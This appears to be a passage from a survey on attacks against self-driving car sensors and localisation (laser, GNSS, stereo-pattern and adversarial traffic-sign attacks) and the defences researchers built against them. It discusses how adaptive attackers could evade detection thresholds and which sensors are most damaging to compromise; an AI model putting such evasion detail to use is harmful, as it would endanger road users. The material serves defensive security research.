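Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built this defence and called it LD³. A camera measures how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and the software compares this with the distance according to the filter and the map. If g is the gap between the two in metres, the software keeps a running total

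S = max(0, previous S + g − 0.6)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds 0.1. In normal driving the gap stayed below 0.6 metres, so S stayed at zero.

The team simulated 562 attacks on recorded drives, some with snow on the road. LD³ detected all of them without a false alarm, on average before the position error reached half a metre. This perfect score is less surprising because the team had chosen the thresholds on the same drives, though LD³ also scored perfectly on a separate night-time drive. The tests left out junctions and other places without lane markings, where LD³ does not work, but only 0.8% of the attacks the team analysed reached their goal in such places.

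After an alarm, the car brakes to a stop in its lane. It must still steer as it slows, so the software has to decide how much to rely on the camera and how much on the filter. It adds up how far each has recently placed the car from the lane centre, then gives each a penalty, with a higher penalty meaning less weight. If the totals are s₁ and s₂, the first source's penalty is √(s₁/s₂) and the second's is the inverse. If one total is four times the other, the source with the larger total gets a penalty of 2 and the other gets 0.5. The software can therefore limit the damage without first identifying which source is under attack.

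This step matters as much as the alarm. When the team let the car brake but keep steering by the filter alone, more than 75% of the attacks on one motorway drive still succeeded, even though LD³ detected them all. With the penalties, every car stopped inside its lane.

The team also ran closed-loop tests with a full-size test vehicle in a car park, at 2 and 4 metres per second. The vehicle stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre with LD³, but without it drifted more than 2 metres before the team stopped it by remote control. However, the lane position in this test came from the map and the vehicle's unaltered localisation, not from a camera.

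An adaptive attacker who knows the thresholds could hold the error at 0.7 metres without setting off the alarm. If the attacker could also predict the lane detector's rare large errors, the undetected error could reach 1.29 metres. Shen, Luo and colleagues consider this safe because an attack on the local roads in their data needs 1.3 metres to succeed. But in the 2020 study, the edge of a typical local road was 0.9 metres away, so an undetected error could be large enough for an attack to succeed on a narrow road.

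### False walls and the inertial check

Attackers can also target the position estimated from LiDAR. Some vehicles have no stored map and use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which works out the vehicle's movement by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier ones. In a street full of corners and walls, the genuine points usually outweigh a few false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this with a false wall whose shape pulls the match in one consistent direction. The wall also moves between scans, so the software keeps pairing the wrong points and the errors add up.

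Nagata and colleagues simulated a roadside attacker at 100 places on each of three recorded courses, with three SLAM programs. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. The average success rate was 87%, compared with 23% for a false wall that stayed still. In an indoor test with real equipment, the rate was close to 100% for all three programs. However, they got that figure by running each program 100 times on recorded data with different random starting values, so it reflects the software's behaviour more than the reliability of the laser attack. The LiDAR was a Velodyne VLP-16, which lacks the random timing and pulse fingerprinting described earlier, and they expect both protections to limit the attack.

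Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the LiDAR-based motion with dead reckoning, which calculates movement from inertial sensors and wheel rotation alone. A laser cannot affect either. The software combines the disagreement in direction and in speed into one score:

D = w₁ × (direction error) + w₂ × (speed error)

When D passes a threshold, the software discards the SLAM position and continues by dead reckoning. Once the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new track to the old one.

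In simulation, the defence's detections had 96% precision and 97% recall, and it prevented the sudden jump in position. The team did not test it on a real vehicle or against an adaptive attack, and they acknowledge that the weights w₁ and w₂ are hard to set for an unfamiliar route. The software joins the two tracks as if the vehicle had kept a constant velocity between them. If a car responded to the alarm by braking from 10 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared, it would cover 21 metres in three seconds, but the software would calculate 30.

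### How long dead reckoning stays useful

A constant error a in measured acceleration becomes a position error of at²/2 after t seconds. If a is 0.05 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by 2.5 centimetres after one second, 0.6 metres after five and 2.5 metres after ten. Wheel sensors measure speed directly and avoid most of this growth. But if the heading is wrong by one degree, a car travelling at 20 metres per second drifts sideways by 35 centimetres every second. Nagata and colleagues cite 29 centimetres as enough to cause a lane departure on an ordinary road.

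They do not report how long their dead reckoning remains accurate enough to steer by. Shen, Luo and colleagues report discouraging results for a related method, which predicts a car's motion from its control commands. On a winding route, its predictions were off by an average of 1.08 metres within one second, and a detector based on them did little better than guessing. Dead reckoning with good inertial sensors should stay accurate for longer, but probably only long enough to get the car through a brief attack or bring it to a stop.

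Detection can continue for longer than this because ISD-SLAM compares speed and direction at each moment and does not need an accurate position. Slow attacks are harder to detect. A false drift of 10 centimetres per second changes the apparent direction of a car travelling at 20 metres per second by only 0.3 degrees, but it adds up to 0.9 metres in nine seconds.

Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, address the satellite version of this problem. Their software compares the distance between successive satellite positions with the distance that onboard sensors measured, and a neural network follows how the mismatch develops. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) takes the same approach. If an attack adds a false movement δ each second and the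 comparison has a random error σ, the signal after n seconds is nδ, while the random errors add up to only about σ√n. The ratio between them is

√n × δ/σ

With δ = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.3 metres, the attack is undetectable in one second of data, but after 36 seconds its signal-to-noise ratio is two.

That is slow compared with an attack that takes less than 30 seconds on average, and the calculation assumes that the onboard errors are random. A constant inertial error grows along with the attack, so waiting longer does not help distinguish the two. Localisation filters normally estimate and correct these constant errors, partly by using satellite positions. A patient attacker might therefore get the filter to treat the false drift as a fault in the inertial sensors.

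*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* proposes a check outside the filter that compares the manoeuvre implied by the satellite positions, such as a turn, with what the camera shows. This could expose a false route but is probably too coarse to reveal a sideways drift of less than a metre.

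## Redundant sensors with a guarantee: what it assumes and what it costs to compute

None of the defences described so far puts a firm limit on how wrong the car's final estimate can be. Control engineers have developed methods that do, even if an attacker replaces some of the readings with any values they choose, as long as enough of the other sensors are correct.

### Interval fusion

Keith Marzullo devised the best-known rule of this kind in the 1980s, for computers that had to agree on the time. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, 2016) applied it to vehicles under attack. Each sensor gives an interval: its reading plus or minus the largest error its specification allows. If n sensors measure the same quantity and at most f of them are false, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The software finds all the points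 that lie in at least n − f intervals and keeps the span from the smallest to the largest.

Suppose a car is 27 metres behind another and measures the gap with three sensors, at most one of which is wrong. The camera gives 24–30 metres and the radar 26–28, while an attacker makes the LiDAR report 40–43. Only the points from 26 to 28 metres lie in two intervals, so the software outputs that range. The LiDAR's interval does not overlap it, so the software can identify the LiDAR reading as wrong and discard it.

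A subtler attacker makes the LiDAR report 28–31 metres. This interval overlaps the camera's between 28 and 30, so the answer widens to 26–30 metres. The LiDAR's interval now overlaps the answer, so the software has no basis for rejecting it. The attacker can't widen the false interval to do more damage, because each sensor's interval has a known width.

The fused interval still contains the true distance, so a car that plans for the near end will never assume more room than it has. But the attacker can make the car too cautious. If the LiDAR reports 23–26 metres, the fused interval becomes 24–28 metres, and the car may brake for a gap two metres shorter than the uncompromised sensors indicate.

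The width of the answer depends on the share of false sensors. If f is less than a third of n, the answer is no wider than at least one correct sensor's interval. If f is between a third and a half, the answer is no wider than the widest interval, which may be a false one. Once f reaches half, its width has no limit. A fourth sensor would therefore improve the guarantee in the example, even though the car could still tolerate only one false reading.

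The effect of an attack also depends on which sensor the attacker chooses. With the example's intervals of 6, 2 and 3 metres, correct readings can produce an answer 5 metres wide even without an attack. Attacking the camera, the least precise sensor, cannot increase this worst-case width, but attacking the radar or the LiDAR raises it to 6 metres. Ivanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general and conclude that designers should protect their most precise sensors first.

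### False alarms and the order of readings

Ivanov and colleagues assume a stronger attacker than one with a laser at the roadside. This attacker controls a sensor from inside and can read the other sensors' messages on the car's shared network before sending a false one. The order in which the sensors send their messages therefore affects how much damage the attacker can do.

The team simulated three military robots driving in a line at 10 mph, each with two wheel sensors, a satellite receiver and a camera to measure speed. The software raised an alarm if the fused interval reached 9.5 or 10.5 mph. All the alarms were false. When the least precise sensors sent their readings first, the interval reached the upper limit in 15% of runs and the lower limit in 17%. When the most precise sensors sent first, there were no alarms, because an attacker who controlled a precise sensor had to send before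 seeing the other readings. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* (2014), by the same researchers, adds that a sensor known to be hard to spoof, such as an inertial unit, should send last.

On a real robot with three speed sensors, sending the most precise readings first reduced the average width of the estimated speed range under attack from 0.65 to 0.40 metres per second. The order probably matters less against a roadside attacker, who cannot read the network. But such an attacker can still measure the gap between two cars independently and choose a false reading that just overlaps the others.

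Past readings can also narrow the range. Suppose the last answer was 26–28 metres and the gap can change by at most half a metre between readings. The new distance must then be between 25.5 and 28.5 metres, which narrows the range under the subtle attack from 26–30 metres to 26–28.5. If the software keeps using each answer to limit the next and the attack continues, the upper limit rises by half a metre with each reading and reaches 30 metres after four. At ten readings a second, using past readings delays the attack's full effect by less than half a second.

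### Sensors that measure different things

Interval fusion works only if all the sensors measure the same quantity. A satellite receiver measures position and a wheel sensor measures speed, so software needs a model of the car's motion to compare them. An observer is a program that combines such a model with readings over time to estimate the car's full state, including its position and speed. The Kalman filter in the previous section is one example.

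Secure state estimation can use a whole bank of observers, each with a different group of sensors. Yang, Murguia and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Observer Based Estimation Framework for Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Attacks*, extended an earlier design of this kind to a much wider class of systems. With p sensors, of which at most s are under attack, it works like this:

1. The software runs one observer for every group of p − s sensors and one for every smaller group of p − 2s.
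2. It compares each large group's estimate with the estimates of all the small groups inside it, and records the largest difference.
3. It uses the estimate of the large group whose largest difference is smallest.

At least one large group contains no attacked sensors, so its differences are small. Every other large group has at most s attacked sensors, so it contains at least one small group with no attacked sensors. If the software picks a large group that includes attacked sensors, that group's estimate must still be close to the estimate of an unattacked small group. The attacker can therefore cause only a limited error, however extreme the false readings are.

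Choosing p − s sensors to include is the same as choosing s to leave out. If C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from p, the number of observers is

C(p, s) + C(p, 2s)

For five sensors with two under attack, the total is 10 + 5 = 15. For nine sensors with four under attack, it is 126 + 9 = 135, and for fifteen with seven under attack, it is 6,435 + 15 = 6,450.

Even the last figure is probably feasible, because an observer that tracks only a few quantities needs little arithmetic. A modern processor could probably update several thousand in a tenth of a second. Much more computation would be needed if every group required its own run of a neural network, as it would with early or mid-level fusion. With late fusion, each detector runs once and the observers share the results.

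A harder requirement is that every group of p − 2s sensors must be able to estimate the full state alone. In all three cases p − 2s is one, so each sensor would have to be sufficient by itself. A wheel sensor cannot determine a car's position, however many other sensors the car has. The number of attacks the design can tolerate therefore depends on the least informative group of sensors.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker keeps to the same sensors, because an observer that has used false readings needs time to recover. To identify the attacked sensors, Yang and colleagues collect results over 50 to 200 time steps. At ten readings a second, that would take 5 to 20 seconds, while the satellite attack on Apollo's filter took less than 30 seconds on average. Yang and colleagues tested the design only on small mathematical examples, none of which modelled a car.

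### Cheaper methods and what they give up

*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang and Lv, 2021) also compares groups but replaces the observers with simple averages. The method is for platoons in which each vehicle uses several sensors to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead. The software averages every group of p − s readings and checks how far each reading in the group is from that average. It then uses the average of the group whose readings agree best.

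Yang and Lv prove that if fewer than half of the sensors are under attack, their method's error is at most three times the largest error any unattacked sensor can make. They also prove that no method can work once half are under attack. If half the readings are 27 metres and half are 40, the data don't show which half is right. Their method uses only current readings, so it still works if the attacker switches from one sensor to another.

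The limit is rather loose when one sensor is much less precise than the rest. In the earlier example the camera can be wrong by 3 metres, so the limit allows an error of up to 9 metres. Suppose the camera reads 28.5 metres, the radar 27 and the attacked LiDAR 29.5. The camera and the LiDAR agree best, so the software reports 29 metres, 2 more than the true distance. Interval fusion would at least have given a range that included the true distance.

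Limiting the damage from a false sensor is easier than identifying the sensor. Yang and Lv simulated a LiDAR, a radar and an ultrasonic sensor, and attacked the ultrasonic sensor by adding random errors, typically of several metres, to its readings. The software correctly identified the attacked sensor in only 13 of 20 time steps.

Interval fusion needs the least computation. According to *Time/Computationally Optimal Network Architecture* (2013), software can do it by sorting the intervals, which takes time proportional to n log n for n intervals. The table compares the work for one update, where each interval has two end points.

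| Sensors | Attacked | Observers in the bank | Averages | End points to sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 4 | 135 | 126 | 18 |
| 15 | 7 | 6,450 | 6,435 | 30 |

A small change in one sensor's interval can make the answer from Marzullo's rule jump. In the earlier example, a LiDAR interval of 30–33 metres just touches the camera's, and the answer is 26–30 metres. If the LiDAR interval moves up by a centimetre, the answer shrinks to 26–28 metres. A variant by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids this jump by taking the (f + 1)th largest lower end and the (f + 1)th smallest upper end, which gives 26–30 metres in both cases. However, its answer can be wider than Marzullo's, even when the false reading is as obvious as 40–43 metres.

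Other researchers avoid running a full bank of observers by using logic solvers or compressed sensing, which looks for an explanation of the data in which few sensors are false. Yang and colleagues note that the versions of these methods for nonlinear systems leave out noise and disturbances. This omission is serious for a car because an attacker can hide a small false signal in the noise.

### One cause, several false sensors

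All these guarantees assume a limit on how many sensors give false readings, and counting the sensors on a car does not establish that limit. The sensors face different ways, so only some can see a particular pedestrian, and those may fail together.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several sensors wrong at once. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is then about 0.03%. If a shared cause also makes all three wrong 0.1% of the time, the total rises to about 0.13%. Going from three sensors to five would almost eliminate the 0.03% but leave the 0.1% unchanged. These odds are a guide only to accidental failures, because an attacker will deliberately look for a shared cause.

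The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports one such cause. The research, led by Sara Rampazzi, concerns stereo cameras, which measure distance by matching the same detail in two images. If the cameras are a distance B apart, the lenses have focal length F and a detail shifts by d between the images, its distance is

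Z = FB/d

On a striped surface, each stripe looks like its neighbours, so the software can match the wrong stripes. If the true shift is 10 pixels but the wrong match gives 15, an object 30 metres away appears 20 metres away.

The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place could be enough, and ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

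Suppose a car treats a conventional stereo algorithm, a neural network that uses the same two cameras, and a LiDAR as three sensors. The stripes might lead both stereo methods to estimate 19–21 metres, while the LiDAR correctly gives 29–31 metres. With f = 1, interval fusion would report 19–21 metres and discard the LiDAR reading as false. The guarantee fails because a single pattern has produced two false readings.

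Rampazzi's team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the university's announcement gives no success rates. A second pair of cameras with a different spacing might also help, because a mismatch by one stripe would give a different wrong distance with each pair.

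*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes another attack, called "perspective-shift", which researchers from Munich presented at VehicleSec 2026. The attacker sticks a special film over a LiDAR or a camera to shift its view. If films shifted both views by the same angle, the two sensors would agree on the wrong position. A shift of one degree would make a pedestrian 30 metres away appear about half a metre to the side. The attacker would have to touch both sensors, so this is a threat to parked cars rather than moving ones. Radar does not use light, so comparing it with the other two might reveal the shift, although its angular resolution is poor.

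An attacker can also target several sensors separately. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes an attack on a system that estimated its tilt by fusing three sensors with a Kalman filter. The attacker controlled the estimate by spoofing all three in a certain sequence with magnetic and acoustic signals, which would have violated any assumption that fewer than half the sensors are compromised.

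Ordinary faults also count toward the number of false sensors the guarantee allows. If an attacker deceives one of three sensors while another has a brief fault, two are false and the guarantee no longer applies. Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Security of cyber-physical systems in the presence of transient sensor faults*, aim to distinguish such temporary faults from attacks. Sensors that all work correctly can still disagree if the software's record of their positions and angles is out of date. Bulusu, in *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists this calibration drift among the faults that mislead fusion.

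### A certificate for a learned fusion model

Voting between whole sensors cannot protect a car with only a camera and a LiDAR, because if one gives false data, the other cannot outvote it. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) offers a different guarantee for neural networks that fuse two or more sensors. The guarantee holds even if an attacker corrupts all the sensors at once, as long as the attacker changes only a limited number of pixels or points from each.

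They tested it on a network that marks which parts of a street scene are free road, using a camera image and a depth image, for example from a LiDAR. Each image has 465,750 pixels. The software randomly keeps 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels, blanks out the rest and runs the network. It repeats this 100 times with new random choices, and each pixel gets the label it received most often.

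An attacker who changes a few pixels affects only the runs that happen to include one of them. Let P be the share of all possible random choices that include no changed pixel. If the winning label has a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, the attacker can at worst take 1 − P from the winner and give it to the runner-up. The label is therefore safe if

p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2(1 − P)

The software has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from 100 runs, so it uses cautious limits for both. If the team's settings are right, the chance that it wrongly certifies even one pixel in a scene is at most 0.1%. The certificate holds against an attacker who knows everything about the network.

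The certificate covers only a tiny number of changed pixels. P must be at least one half even if every run gives the same label. Each changed camera pixel appears in about 1.9% of the random choices and each changed depth pixel in about 0.2%. If equal numbers of pixels change in both images, P falls below one half after about 31 changes in each. With only 100 runs, the limit is lower. An adversarial patch on a nearby car can easily change thousands of pixels, and a laser attack can remove every LiDAR point on a pedestrian. The certificate therefore does not cover the physical attacks described in the earlier sections.

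Wang and colleagues compared MMCert with an older method that samples from both images as a single pool, and MMCert gave better guarantees in every setting they tried. One reason is that the designer can choose how much to sample from each sensor. Keeping fewer pixels from the sensor that is easier to attack improves the guarantee, but the designer has to know in advance which sensor that is, as with fixed weights in ordinary fusion.

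The method also needs a specially trained network, because the usual training gives poor results on images that are almost entirely blank. The road test used only 58 scenes, and it certified the labels of individual pixels, not the position of a pedestrian or the car's planned path.

More runs give a stronger certificate, but the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of runs. If a single run took 20 milliseconds, 100 runs one after another would take two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. Running them in parallel would be faster but would need far more hardware. To finish all 100 within a tenth of a second, one processor would have to complete each run in a millisecond or less.

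## Physical attacks tested on commercial traffic-sign recognition

Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far on published models or open-source driving software, because manufacturers keep their own software secret. It is therefore hard to say how many would work on commercial cars. Traffic-sign recognition is one of the few functions outsiders have been able to check. A neural network finds stop signs and speed limits in the camera image and the car shows them on its dashboard, so a passenger can compare the display with the real sign.

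*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently deceived one commercial car in real driving. The few later tests on commercial cars also covered one model each, so the results provide little evidence about other cars.

### Four cars and three published attacks

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four models from leading US car brands for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They call the cars C1 to C4. To protect the manufacturers, they published a list of five models that includes one they had not tested.

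The team focused on removal attacks that put an adversarial patch on a sign. They chose the only three published attacks that had succeeded in hiding physical signs from models the attacker could not access: RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues (2017), SIB, by Zhao and colleagues (2019), and FTE, by Jia and colleagues (2022). The team computed each patch against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and checked whether it also worked on the cars.

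They drove towards the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) on a sunny rooftop, three times for each combination of patch and sign function. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign. Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed. The other two hid a stop sign from C2 in every run.

| Car | Successful removal attacks | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | None | No |
| C2 | Two, both on stop signs, in 3 of 3 runs | Yes |
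| C3 | None | Yes |
| C4 | None | Yes |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. Jia and colleagues had reported success with FTE against a commercial system, and Wang and colleagues conclude that this result does not generalise. But they also found that a commercial system can be much easier to deceive than the academic models, as C2's stop-sign function was.

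Three runs per test are very few, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of tests. The zeros are convincing as a group, but a single zero does not show that a particular car is safe from a particular patch.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars did something that the published models do not, so they showed each car a sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present. These cars store a sign's type and location once they detect it, and keep both until they have finished responding to it. The team calls this spatial memorisation.

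Manufacturers presumably added the feature for convenience, so that a car keeps a speed limit in memory when a lorry blocks the camera's view. It also makes signs harder for an attacker to hide. Suppose the camera takes ten frames of a stop sign as the car approaches, and one correct detection is enough for the car to store the sign. If a patch hides the sign in only the last five frames, its success rate per frame is 50%, but the attack fails because the car has already stored the sign.

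Suppose there is no stop sign, and the attacker puts up a pattern that the network misclassifies as one in the last five frames. The success rate per frame is again 50%, but the car stores a sign that does not exist, so the attack succeeds completely.

The same asymmetry appears if the errors fall at random. With a 50% chance of success in each frame, a removal attack has to succeed ten times in a row:

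0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

An injection attack has to succeed only once:

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Requiring more detections before the car stores a sign would make injection attacks harder but removal attacks easier. For example, suppose a removal attack works in 90% of frames and an injection attack works in 10%. If the car needs only one detection in ten frames, the removal attack succeeds in 35% of approaches and the injection attack in 65%. If it needs three, the removal attack succeeds in 93% and the injection attack in 7%.

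Memory alone cannot explain the road results, because C1 resisted every patch without it and the only car the patches deceived, C2, has it. The patches must have fooled C2 for nearly the whole approach, since it would have remembered the sign after even a brief correct detection. Differences in the cars' networks, cameras and training data probably also affected the results, but the team could not examine them.

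### Revised success rates

Wang and colleagues propose two new measures that take memory into account. They divide the approach into segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the approach is d metres long, the car's speed is v and storing a sign takes time t, the number of segments is

m = d/(vt)

Let pᵢ be the rate at which a removal attack succeeds in segment i, and qᵢ the rate for an injection attack. The success rates for the whole approach are then

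removal = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

injection = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₘ)

If the rates in each segment are equal, a removal attack can never be more likely to succeed than an injection attack.

The team recalculated the success of the three removal attacks against the public detectors, this time in the white-box setting.

| Attack | Success per frame | Success over the approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
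| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

When the patches were tested on a detector other than the one they were computed for, their average success rate fell from about 39% to 12.6%. This is much closer than the original papers' 51.6% to the 6.67% measured on the cars.

The new measures also change which research looks worthwhile. Some improvements to attacks raised success per frame by more than 20 percentage points but success over the vehicle's whole approach to the sign by only about one point. In the ten-frame example, raising a removal attack's success per frame from 50% to 70% raises its success over the approach from 0.1% to only 2.8%. The old measure could also reverse the order of difficulty, making a paper's removal attack look easier than its injection attack when it was much harder.

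These recalculated rates are estimates and may be too low. Multiplying the segment rates treats errors in different segments as independent, but the same patch in the same light will often cause a network to make errors many times in a row. If the errors always occurred together, a 50% rate per frame would mean a 50% rate per approach.

Speed also affects whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a car can read a sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to store it. At 5 mph, the approach lasts about 27 half-second segments, and a removal attack with an 80% chance of working in each segment almost never works in all of them. At 50 km/h, there are about four segments, and the same attack succeeds 41% of the time. The slow rooftop drives were therefore a hard test for the attacks, and the cars might do worse at normal speeds.

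### False signs on two commercial systems

The cars' memory should make it easier to inject a false sign than to hide a real one, but the 2024 study did not test injection attacks on its cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on two commercial systems in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They printed posters that look like street art or advertising but that a network classifies as a traffic sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% mistook such an image for a real sign.

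The team drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to the side. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard or central screen showed the false sign, which was a 5 km/h speed limit or, for one of the cars, a warning of children crossing. The overall success rate was 97%. After each run, the researchers moved the car away and made sure it no longer retained the sign, so that earlier runs could not affect later ones.

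This fits the prediction well but does not isolate the effect of memory. The speed-limit poster also fooled the public detector it was designed for in at least 96% of frames, by day and at night, so it might have worked on a car without memory. The stop-sign poster would be a better test because it worked in only 48% of frames at night. Ma and colleagues argue that memory could raise this to 100% over a whole approach, but they did not test the stop-sign poster on a commercial car.

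A single detection may not make a vehicle stop if it comes too late. In a simulation, the new stop-sign poster made the vehicle stop in all ten trials, while patterns from earlier attacks never did. The team attribute the difference to range. In their outdoor recordings, the new poster worked from as far as 30 metres, but one of the older patterns worked only from about 15 metres.

### Overstated attacks and untested products

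The results partly support the view that laboratory tests overstate the danger of these attacks. Most of the published patches failed on most of the cars, and an attack that succeeds in a high share of frames often has little effect by the time the car reaches the sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection still had no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

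These results do not show that untested cars are safe from such attacks. The patches were two to seven years old when the study appeared, and the team had not adapted them to any of the cars. An attacker who owns the same model as the target could try many patches and keep the one that works. C2, a car from a leading brand, failed every time against two of the six patches, and a buyer cannot find out which car it is.

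UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, warned in its press release of cars ignoring road signs, speeding and braking without cause. The release suggests a more general weakness than the 28 failed combinations support, and the researchers observed what the cars displayed, not whether they braked or sped up. The warning has held up better for injection attacks. The lead author, Ningfei Wang, said in the release that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected", and the 97% success rate came eight months later.

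The evidence therefore gives reason to doubt the effectiveness of old removal patches and to worry about false signs. The cars' memory of signs has no obvious connection to security, yet it protected them from removal patches and exposed them to false signs. Outsiders discovered this only by experiment, and a software update could change it without their knowledge. A defence against stop-sign patches, such as the ensemble in the next section, could therefore perform quite differently in a car with memory than in a test on single frames. Baidu's Apollo software also has tolerance mechanisms, which affect what happens when false detections reach the planner.

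### What UN Regulation 155 requires

Manufacturers know how their own systems behave. In countries that apply *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), they must show an approval authority how they manage cybersecurity before it approves a new type of vehicle. The regulation requires an "exhaustive risk assessment", proportionate protection against the risks the assessment identifies, and enough testing before approval to verify that the protection works. The authority must refuse approval if any of these is missing.

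Altered or fake road signs do not appear in the regulation's list of threats. The closest entries are these:

- false messages, including satellite-positioning messages, for which the vehicle must verify "authenticity and integrity"
- interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors
- manipulation of the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor

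None of these fits a printed poster well, because the camera records the poster accurately and there is no message to authenticate. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats "to electrical or electronic components", so a manufacturer could argue that a poster lies outside its scope. It also notes that comparing data from different sources could help against manipulated sensor data. For a false speed limit, that might mean checking the camera's reading against a map.

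However, the risk assessment must cover the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk". After two published studies on commercial cars, a manufacturer would find it hard to justify leaving out adversarial signs. The regulation is much less clear about what the manufacturer then has to prove, because it sets no standard attack, number of test drives or maximum success rate. The authority checks documents and tests a sample of the security measures, focusing on risks that the assessment rates as high. If a manufacturer rates adversarial signs as a low risk, the authority may never test for them.

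The public is unlikely to see the results, because authorities must keep manufacturers' proprietary information confidential. Amendments now under discussion would not change much. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a UN working party adopted a draft in September 2026 to clarify the regulation's scope, with a vote to follow in March 2027. Other 2026 proposals summarised by GlobalAutoRegs cover topics such as vehicles built in several stages, separate approval of components, and risks from companies that operate automated vehicles.

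The duty to monitor attacks after approval may matter more for adversarial signs, because new signs of this kind appear faster than new types of car. UNECE requires manufacturers to report relevant information on new attacks at least once a year and to confirm that their protections still work. If the approval authority finds that a protection no longer works, it can require the manufacturer to fix it.

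## An ensemble of camera detectors on an embedded computer

An attacker who buys the same car as the target can spend weeks tuning a stop-sign patch to fool its camera detector, because the detector stays the same until the next software update. In *AdROD* (short for "adversarially robust object detection"), Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to remove this advantage by generating new detectors for every camera frame and combining up to ten of them in an ensemble. AdROD resists patches well in most of their tests, but ten detectors need much more computing time than one, and the car keeps moving while they run.

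### How a small network generates detectors

A HyperNetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another neural network. AdROD's HyperNetwork turns a list of random numbers into a variant of YOLO-small, a widely used camera detector. The car draws new random numbers for each frame, so even an attacker who knows the whole design cannot know which variants the car will use next.

An ordinary HyperNetwork has to produce every weight of the detector. For YOLO-small, it needs about 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector itself, and it is hard to train. Wu and colleagues keep the original weights and generate only a correction to them. If Θ is the table of weights in one layer, with b rows and a columns, the variant's weights are

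Θ′ = Θ + BA

where B has b rows and r columns, and A has r rows and a columns. The number r is the rank of the correction. In a layer with 256 rows and 256 columns, Θ holds 65,536 weights, but with r = 4, A and B hold only 2,048 numbers between them. These low-rank updates cut the HyperNetwork to about 10 million parameters, 1.6% of the ordinary size.

The team chose the rank by experiment. A rank of 1 badly reduced accuracy, and a rank of 64 made training unstable. Accuracy on clean images was best at rank 32, but higher ranks made the ensemble easier to attack, so they settled on a rank of 4. Training took about ten hours on one graphics card and used only clean images.

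### Why a patch tuned to one variant fails on others

An attacker computes a patch that exploits peculiarities of one detector's weights. AdROD's training therefore penalises detector variants whose weights are too similar.

Varying only the detectors' weights did not help much. Wu and colleagues tested photographs of stop signs with a digitally added patch from SysAdv, a published removal attack. They counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector missed the sign, misclassified it or drew its box in the wrong place. The patch succeeded in 72.8% of frames against the original detector and 61.3% against an ensemble whose detectors differed only in their weights. An earlier project with some of the same researchers had used generated weights to protect LiDAR detectors. Wu and colleagues explain that false LiDAR points usually leave most of a car's shape intact, while a patch corrupts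 the features that a camera detector relies on.

They therefore made each variant process a different version of the image. The software divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and shuffles the pixels within each block. The order depends on the variant's random numbers and differs for red, green and blue. During training, the variants learn to detect objects in images shuffled this way. No pixel moves more than three places in any direction, so the outline of a sign remains, but the fine pattern of a patch differs between variants.

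The patch succeeded in 49.8% of frames with shuffling alone and in 19.5% with both shuffling and different weights. Shuffling does not work as an add-on to an existing detector. When the team shuffled images for the original YOLO-small without retraining it, attack success rose to 83.4%, and mean average precision on clean images fell from 56.2 to 13.2.

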